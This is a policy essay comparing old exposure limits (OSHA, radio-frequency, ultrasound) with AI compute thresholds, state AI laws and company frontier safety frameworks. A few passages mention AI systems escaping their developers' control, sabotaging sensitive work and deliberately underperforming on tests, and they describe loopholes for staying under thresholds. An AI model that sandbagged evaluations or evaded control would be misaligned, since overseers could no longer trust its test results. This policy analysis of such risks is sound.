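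Officials disagreed widely about that further factor. For acrylonitrile, the chemical behind the proposed soda-bottle ban, the workplace limit was 4,500 micrograms per cubic metre. New York's guideline for outdoor air was 258 and Kansas City's was 0.25, both derived from that limit. In effect, New York had divided by about 17 and Kansas City by 18,000. Using the EPA's estimates of how strongly acrylonitrile causes cancer, Robinson and Paxman calculate that exposure at New York's guideline level would cause about 17,500 cancers per million people, compared with 17 at Kansas City's. The officials had assumed, wrongly for a carcinogen, that the workplace limit was a level without effects and that they only had to settle the size of the safety factor.

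### The update that failed

OSHA's limits were much harder to change than to adopt. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the agency's attempt to lower the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk at the existing limit, so the old limit stayed in place if the evidence was unclear.

To explain "significant", the opinion also contrasted a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour, and added that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA has nevertheless usually treated one death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as the mark of a significant risk, though it has occasionally suggested that smaller risks might count. Like the FDA's one in a million, the figure came to be used for a purpose it was not originally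 given.

By 1988 OSHA had issued standards for only 24 individual substances, and it calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at that pace. So in 1989 it covered 428 substances in one rule. It lowered 212 limits, added 164, left 51 unchanged and raised one, according to OSHA (1993). It started from ACGIH's latest list and considered only substances for which that list was stricter than the law or had a limit where the law had none. OSHA discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms. It estimated that 4.5 million workers were exposed above the new limits and that compliance would prevent 683 deaths a year.

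Industry groups and the main American trade union federation sued. The industry groups argued that OSHA had dealt with too many substances too quickly, and the federation argued that many of the new limits were too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, including the 405 decisions that nobody had challenged individually.

Judge Fay's opinion in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992) allowed OSHA to combine substances in one rule but required evidence for each limit separately. OSHA had rarely estimated how many workers a particular chemical would harm at the old limit or the new one. It relied on a single study for bismuth telluride, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the proposed concentration, and cited no study for aluminium welding fumes. It also left the limit for vinyl bromide at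 a level where it expected 40 deaths per 1,000 workers, saying it had lacked time for a detailed analysis.

The court also objected to the uncertainty factors. OSHA had set some limits far below the lowest harmful concentration and defended this as normal scientific practice. The judges wanted to know how the agency had chosen the factor for each substance. Toxicologists would struggle to explain how even the customary factor of 100 was chosen.

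Criticisms of the 1989 rule were often fair, but the ruling against it restored the 1971 limits, which had less support. OSHA had adopted those limits without a hearing and had never shown that they met the test the 1989 limits failed.

OSHA tried again in 1995 with a shorter list. It picked 60 priority substances, cut them to 20 and then to seven, and studied those for several years, but issued no rule. Almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's method. Workers' exposure to some of the seven, such as carbon disulfide, had meanwhile fallen substantially without a new rule.

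Changes to individual limits have often needed outside pressure. The limit for hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, had stood at 52 micrograms per cubic metre since the 1940s. *Shiny Science* reports that OSHA issued a new standard in 2006 only after lawsuits in 1997 and 2002 and a court order. The law also requires that industry can feasibly meet the limit, so OSHA chose 5 micrograms, even though it still expected more than 10 lung cancers per 1,000 workers at that level.

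OSHA (2014) announced that 95% of its limits, which covered about 470 substances, had not changed since 1971. It lowered the limits for silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017. OSHA now prints other organisations' limits beside its own and warns that workers may be in danger even when their employer obeys the law. The legal limit for toluene, a common solvent, is 200 ppm, while the government's own workplace research institute recommends 100 and ACGIH recommends 20 (EHS Today, *OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't Protect Workers*).

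### Radio waves

Limits on radio-frequency radiation, which comes from phones, masts and radar, became law in a similar way. The usual measure is the specific absorption rate, the power that each kilogram of the body absorbs. In experiments in the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers trained rats and monkeys to press levers for food and then exposed them to radio waves, typically for an hour or less. At about 4 watts per kilogram, averaged over the whole body, the animals pressed more slowly or stopped, usually as their body temperature rose by around 1°C.

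In 1982, an American standards committee started from 4 watts per kilogram and divided by 10 to set a limit of 0.4. Later standards kept that limit for workers and divided it by 5 for the public, giving 0.08, one-fiftieth of the starting figure. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted both limits in 1996. An international commission of radiation scientists published the same whole-body limits in 1998, and the European Union recommended the public limit to its member states in 1999. Phones must also meet separate limits for the small part of the body closest to them.

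Manufacturers then designed phones around these limits. In 2023 the French regulator found that the iPhone 12 exposed a simulated limb to 5.74 watts per kilogram, above the limit of 4. Apple blamed the test method. Its phones could transmit at higher power when a sensor detected that they were on a table, and Apple turned this feature off in France with a software update. Changing the limit or the test means changing phones designed this way.

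The FCC opened an inquiry into its limits in 2013 and closed it in December 2019 without changing them. In August 2021 a federal appeals court ruled, two to one, that the FCC had not adequately explained this decision. The judges accepted the FCC's reasoning about cancer but found that it had not addressed evidence of other harms below the limits, or questions about children, long-term exposure and the spread of wireless devices since 1996. They took no position on whether the limits were safe, and sent the matter back to the FCC for a better explanation. Four years later the FCC had not provided one, and the 1996 limits remained in force.

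This ruling was milder than the one against OSHA, but in both cases the old limits continued to apply after a court found an agency's reasoning inadequate.

### Diagnostic ultrasound

When Congress gave the FDA new powers over medical devices in 1976, it let manufacturers sell a new device if they could show that it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA therefore based its limits for medical ultrasound on the highest outputs of scanners sold before that date. On the usual measure of average intensity, the limits were 720 milliwatts per square centimetre for blood vessels in the limbs, 430 for the heart, 94 for a fetus and 17 for the eye. Nobody had found that harm to a fetus begins just above 94.

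In the early 1990s the FDA let manufacturers use intensities of up to 720 milliwatts per square centimeter for everything except the eye, if the ultrasound scanner displayed estimates of heating and mechanical stress. This raised the limit for a fetus almost eightfold, to a figure that came from scans of adults' limbs. The FDA now relied on operators to watch the display and keep the output low, although surveys have found that many of them don't understand the displayed numbers.

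Researchers have not shown that diagnostic scans harm human fetuses. But most of the large studies that followed children after birth involved less powerful machines from earlier decades, so they provide less evidence that scans near the present limit are safe.

### When an old number becomes wrong

Age alone is not a reason to reject a limit. The international radiation commission reviewed the evidence in 2020 and kept 4 watts per kilogram as its basis for whole-body exposure. Animals overheat at about the same level as was found in 1982. To show that the limit is too weak, critics need good evidence of harm without significant heating, and scientists dispute the evidence critics have offered. In 2018 a US government study reported heart tumours in male rats exposed for about nine hours a day over two years, but the lowest dose tested was 1.5 watts per kilogram, almost 19 times the limit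 for the public.

Toluene is different because two expert bodies have recommended much lower limits. Many of OSHA's limits are based on immediate effects such as irritation or poisoning. Later research found that lower concentrations can cause disease over many years. The 1971 limits may still prevent the immediate harm that the hygienists had in mind but fail to prevent long-term disease, which matters more.

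A limit can also become wrong without any new discovery about the hazard. According to the 1967 booklet, most limits did not have enough margin for people who worked more than 50% longer than the normal week, or continuously in temperatures above 90°F (32°C). A factory that introduces very long shifts can therefore make its limit unsafe even if the air stays the same. For outdoor air and fetal scans, officials applied a number to people other than those it was based on. They could have allowed for the difference only if they knew what the original number meant.

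### The defence of stable limits

A company that installs ventilation wants to know that the system will still be legal in ten years. The 1989 rule gave employers about four years to install equipment, which would make little sense if the limits changed annually. A fixed number also lets researchers compare one factory or year with another. An inspector can measure the air and issue a fine without having to prove that the exposure is harmful. Compute thresholds for AI appeal to legislators partly for this last reason.

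If the law had automatically adopted each new edition of the hygienists' list, a private committee that included employees of Dow and DuPont would in effect have rewritten federal law every year. ACGIH's current values are also under copyright, so people would have had to buy the list to find out what the law required.

Revision can also weaken a limit, so a demanding procedure for revision protects good limits as well as bad ones. President Trump's order to reconsider the radiation model without new evidence shows why a government should have to justify changing a limit.

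These are good arguments against frequent or careless changes, but they do not justify keeping hundreds of limits for more than fifty years. OSHA's estimate of 683 deaths a year was rough, and the court was right that the agency had not shown where most of the benefit would come from. Even if the true figure were a tenth as high, the delay since 1992 would have led to more than 2,000 deaths, unless employers reduced exposures for other reasons. Some large companies do follow stricter limits of their own. In 2011, the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, supported an update.

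California enforces its own, more extensive list of limits, under legal requirements at least as protective as the federal ones. This gives its employers predictable, enforceable limits without tying them to the 1971 numbers. The federal limits are hard to update largely because OSHA could adopt about 425 of them without a hearing, but needs separate evidence of risk and feasibility to replace each one. Congress could have reduced this imbalance by giving the original limits an expiry date, so that OSHA needed evidence to keep a limit as well as to change it.

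## Training compute thresholds and the first AI laws

In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls this the first living example of a compute threshold. Biden meant the number as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce could define something better. President Trump revoked the order, but 10^26 is now part of California law, and the European Union uses a threshold of 10^25.

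### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. During training, a language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to improve its predictions. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple approximation:

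training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For a model with 400 billion parameters and the same amount of text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is below both thresholds. The larger one is above the European threshold but used only about a third of the compute set by the American threshold.

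The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one example from the guidelines, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

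A model's size alone is a poor guide to how much compute its training took. The Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters that took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because the smaller model's developer used eleven times as much text.

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, partly because a developer may have to make it before training ends. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold.

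People often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second, which measures a computer's speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly gives the 10^26 threshold as a number per second. Biden's order also had a threshold for speed, which applied to computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

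### Why 10^26 and 10^25

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended a White House briefing where an official explained the American figure. The official said the threshold would miss current models but probably catch the next generation, Scharre told Henshall (2023) in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*. The research organisation Epoch estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had taken a fifth of 10^26. Epoch also found that training compute was doubling every six months, which would make it grow fivefold in about 14 months.

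The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping people acquire biological weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 operations, presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field. The order did not specify what would happen if the tests found dangerous abilities.

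In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make companies report every quarter. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was still a proposal that November, according to the AGORA AI policy database's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the rule.

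The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models. At the time, only a handful of companies trained such models, at a cost of tens of millions of euros each.

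Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which put it above the European threshold and below the American one. European legislators wanted to cover the best existing models, while the White House wanted early warning of the next ones. Neither published a calculation showing that models become dangerous at its threshold. The FDA had set its first ultrasound limits in much the same way, basing them on the output of scanners already on sale.

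A company whose model reaches or will reach 10^25 operations of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

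According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company whose model exceeds the European compute threshold can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### State laws after the federal order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had defended the compute threshold as exempting models that testers had already examined and that, on the evidence so far, could not cause critical harm. In this argument, the threshold works like a toxicologist's no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which no harm was seen.

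Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

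New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold as California's law and, after amendments, closely resembles it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 as the threshold for its safety duties.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

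The stopgap figure has therefore outlived the order it came from, much as the hygienists' 1968 list stayed in force after newer editions came out. From 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, a precaution Congress did not take with workplace limits. The state legislature would still have to act on the advice.

### What a FLOP buys

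The same number of FLOPs now produces a more capable model than it did in 2023, whereas a milligram of cyanide is as poisonous as it was then. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between compute and performance, assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly.

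If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take only about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, far below California's threshold. This undermines Wiener's argument, because he relied on tests of models built with the methods of 2024, and those tests can't show that a later model trained with the same amount of compute is harmless.

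Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, makes the problem worse. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate the training text, unless the text is public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters:

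- writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24
- training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24

The total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model don't count toward it. If the developer also published the text, the official total would fall to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission made this rule because much of the public text on the internet now comes from AI models, and a developer often can't tell which text that is or how much compute was used to generate it. But a smaller model trained on public text from a larger one gains some of the larger model's ability, and the compute count doesn't reflect this.

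Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that adjusts a model according to how well it performs tasks. European and Californian law both count the compute used in this stage. But a FLOP used to practise computer hacking may add much more to a model's hacking ability than a FLOP used to read ordinary web pages, so two models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly in hacking ability.

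Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. The 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 1.4 × 10^17 to write a million. With a million tokens, it can try several approaches to a problem and check its work, so it may solve problems it would otherwise fail, even though its training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24 operations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, reinforcement learning and this use of extra compute make initial training compute a misleading proxy.

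The rule for modified models leaves another gap. In the European Union, someone who adapts another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, that is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could download such a model and use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to make it better at hacking without taking on those duties, even though that is more than the threshold for a new model.

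All this weakens premise 1, that the proxy moves with the harm. More compute still tends to produce a more capable model when the methods are the same. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. That seems too strong for models of the same generation, but it is a fair criticism of keeping the same compute threshold for years.

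### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that the proxy is crude. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the number of operations the best measure available in 2024, because no test showed which models were capable enough to be dangerous in general. Compute estimates are also hard to dispute, and a start-up can tell at once that the rules don't apply to it.

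Koessler and colleagues want compute to serve only as a first filter, which can be much less accurate than a safety limit. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer only has to do some paperwork. The Department of Commerce estimated that its proposed reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, which is trivial for firms that spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. Biden's order would have required the developer of a 10^26 FLOP model to file reports but not to stop, which answers the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz's objection that a cure for cancer might need such a model.

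Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. The European Union can correct it by designating a model below its threshold, and the Commission can consider test results, the number of users and access to tools when it does so. Californian officials have no such power, so a developer whose models all stay under 10^26 has no duties under SB 53, however dangerous those models are. A company might also deliberately keep a model just below the threshold, as Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned when Biden signed his order.

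Updating a threshold is hard because there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) that the European Union would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, since many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. The threshold should go up if it is meant to pick out only the most advanced models, but if it is meant to catch every model above some level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach that level with less compute.

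In comments to a California working group, the Institute for Law & AI warned that a threshold can cover systems it shouldn't and also miss systems it should cover. The institute considers updating to be perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind. A single number can't solve these problems. Legislators could raise the compute threshold for routine reporting and use tests of dangerous abilities to bring in smaller models, but those tests would have to be reliable.

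The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which suggests raising it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, experts and European governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the official text is still 10^25.

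### How company policies became law

Legislators have largely left companies to decide which abilities would make a model above the compute threshold too dangerous.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies took adequate precautions. They could base these thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. Governments at the summit also said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, but they had not agreed on any numbers.

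According to GovAI, company policies then served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards. The developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that sets a very high threshold and follows it is therefore in a safer legal position than one that sets a strict threshold and fails to follow it. The European code of practice goes somewhat further by asking companies to build in a safety margin.

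This arrangement may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for its legal duties, separate from the voluntary policy it loosened in February 2026. Yet a legislature that had fixed detailed capability thresholds in 2023 would probably have chosen badly, and would now face the problem OSHA has with its 1971 limits. Requiring companies to publish their thresholds at least lets outsiders compare them.

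Legislators did define the harm that companies have to consider. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York legislature's original bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments brought it into line with California's. Both states' thresholds are far lower than the one in OpenAI's description of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or injuries.

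The definition covers fewer cases than those numbers alone would. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that closely supervised a model while it shut down a hospital network could fall outside the third category. The harm must also come from a single incident, so two hundred unrelated thefts of $10 million each would not meet the threshold, even though the losses would total $2 billion.

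SB 53 also excludes harm from information that people could get in much the same form from other public sources. This is a marginal-risk rule with public information as the baseline.

Legislators also did not put a number on "material". The law does not specify whether a risk becomes material at a one-in-a-million chance of killing 51 people, a one-in-ten chance, or somewhere in between. The severity half of premise 4 now has a legal definition, but each company still chooses the probability threshold.

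European law's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the European market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It includes no figures for deaths or damage.

### The unpublished White House framework

The American federal government has meanwhile moved from compute thresholds to capability tests. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

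Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It designates models as covered based only on their cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

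The administration finalised the voluntary framework by the start of August but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, can see the details.

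There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. These reasons apply less strongly to the general standard, such as how difficult a network a model must be able to break into. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, by lawyers at Linklaters, advises developers to find out whether their models might be covered, which is harder to do because the process is classified.

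A test of hacking ability should be a closer proxy for the danger of cyberattacks than training compute. But anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training text can roughly check whether it exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Researchers outside the White House programme cannot check whether its test is hard enough, whether the testers brought out a model's best performance, or how much danger the agency was willing to accept in setting the threshold.

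## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies publish far more about their thresholds than the White House does about its hacking test. Their policies describe worrying AI abilities in some detail but contain very few numbers. A company has to make several judgements to connect a disaster it fears to a test result, and it can revise any of them later.

### From a feared outcome to a trigger score

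The biological weapons category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. OpenAI begins with an outcome, more frequent terrorist attacks using known germs or chemicals. It then sets the capability threshold by describing an ability that would make such attacks more likely. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help that they could not have got from the tools of 2021. Testers can't watch novices build real weapons, so they give the model proxy tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI decides in advance what score on these tasks suggests that the model may have reached the threshold. If the company concludes that it has, the model needs safeguards against misuse and theft before release.

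The trigger score is the only number in this chain, and the framework does not give it. If a model scores below the trigger, an internal committee may clear it. If it scores above, the committee can treat the threshold as crossed or order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which might be a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. OpenAI's leaders can then reject the committee's recommendation. An OSHA inspector, by contrast, only has to compare a measurement with a published limit.

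OpenAI also requires that a danger meet several criteria before it is tracked. The harm must be plausible, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It must also be measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Premise 1, that the proxy moves with the harm, is therefore a condition for tracking a danger. This avoids thresholds that nobody could test, but it can leave a serious danger without a threshold because it is hard to measure. OpenAI keeps a second list for such cases, which it studies but has set no thresholds for. The list includes a model's ability to work for long periods without human direction and its ability to underperform deliberately in tests.

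### Three current policies

OpenAI has two thresholds for each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers four dangers: AI help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems trusted with sensitive work, and automated research. For each danger, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic does not promise to do alone. The policy sets no test scores that would trigger a threshold because, Anthropic explains, it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed one.

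Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. The company first runs early-warning tests, then makes a broader assessment, including an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels below its existing "critical" ones. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger proportionate assessment and protection when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

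| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Levels | One threshold for each of four dangers | High and Critical | Tracked and critical |
| How the company decides | Written argument in a regular risk report | Trigger scores, then a committee's judgement | Early-warning tests, then a broad assessment |
| What follows | The company's own plan, plus recommendations to the industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Tracked: proportionate measures. Critical: the most rigorous ones |

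OpenAI's version is the oldest of the three. In 2025 the company expected to revise it again before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, after early tests suggested that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, using almost the same definition as in 2025. The company released Astra on 3 September.

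Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. That August, the company paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident. It delayed its largest planned run until the 28th but continued smaller-scale work throughout. Whether this counts as a halt depends on the meaning of "further development", which only OpenAI decides.

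### Triggers on public benchmarks

A few companies have tied a rule directly to a score on a public test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve company policies, including those of the coding-model start-up Magic and Elon Musk's xAI. In 2024 Magic said that if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the company would draw up a full set of tests for dangerous abilities before developing the model much further. In 2025 xAI required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

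Anyone with access to the model can check numbers like these, which is an advantage over a committee's private judgement, but neither number measures a harm. Magic's trigger measures general programming skill, so like a compute threshold it only indicates which models deserve a closer look. The trigger also dated quickly. In January 2025, six months after Magic published its policy, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 66% on LiveCodeBench for R1, a model that anyone could download. The benchmark's maintainers also keep adding new problems, so 50% on a later edition does not show the same skill as 50% in 2024.

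xAI's limit is more obviously weak, because a model that lied in 49 out of 100 tests would pass. The 50% cutoff is a convenient round number that isn't based on any estimate of harm.

Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and built a private version from more recent software flaws. A company that had written a particular ExploitBench score into its policy would have had to either keep a score that no longer meant much or change the policy.

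### Rule-out tests

Most companies use easy tests only to show that a model is not dangerous. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. That is hard to test, so Anthropic first checked whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do these tasks could hardly replace a researcher, so Anthropic would need no further tests for that threshold. If the model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the threshold itself.

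If every dangerous model can do an easy task, a model that fails it is not dangerous. But a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because many harmless models may also be able to do the task.

Some invented figures show how much each result is worth. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, that 98% of dangerous models would pass an easy test, and that 20% of harmless models would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it fails is

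(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.3%

After a pass, the chance is about 35%, which is a good reason for more testing but far from proof. Now suppose that AI models in general improve until 95% of harmless ones pass as well:

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 95% | 4% | 10% |

When almost every model passes, a pass leaves the testers' estimate at about 10%, where it started. A fail would still be mildly reassuring, but fewer than one model in twenty now fails. A saturated rule-out test therefore rarely gives the company evidence of safety, and a pass is not evidence of danger.

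Toxicologists whose chemical fails a test are in a better position than a company whose model passes an easy biology test. If rats on the top dose have damaged livers, the toxicologists have seen the chemical do harm, and they can look at lower doses to find where the harm stops. The company has not seen its model do any harm and has no lower doses to look at, so it needs a harder test, which usually takes longer and costs more.

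Even a fail is weaker evidence of safety when testers put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities (premise 2). In the first row of the table, dangerous models almost never fail. If poor prompting or missing tools made 30% of them fail, the chance that a model that failed is dangerous would be 4% instead of 0.3%. Besides a low score, Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required staff to map how an ability could lead to harm, test a version of the model without safety training, allow for the tools and extra training a realistic attacker might use, and forecast how much results would improve before the next round of tests.

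OpenAI takes similar precautions, but it treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. That is a sensible view of elicitation, but it is in tension with using tests to rule out an ability, which requires an upper bound.

### The zone of ambiguity

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level for the first time. This level includes protection against criminals stealing the model and software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

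In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained why it was giving up much of this system. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial had not resolved the uncertainty, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

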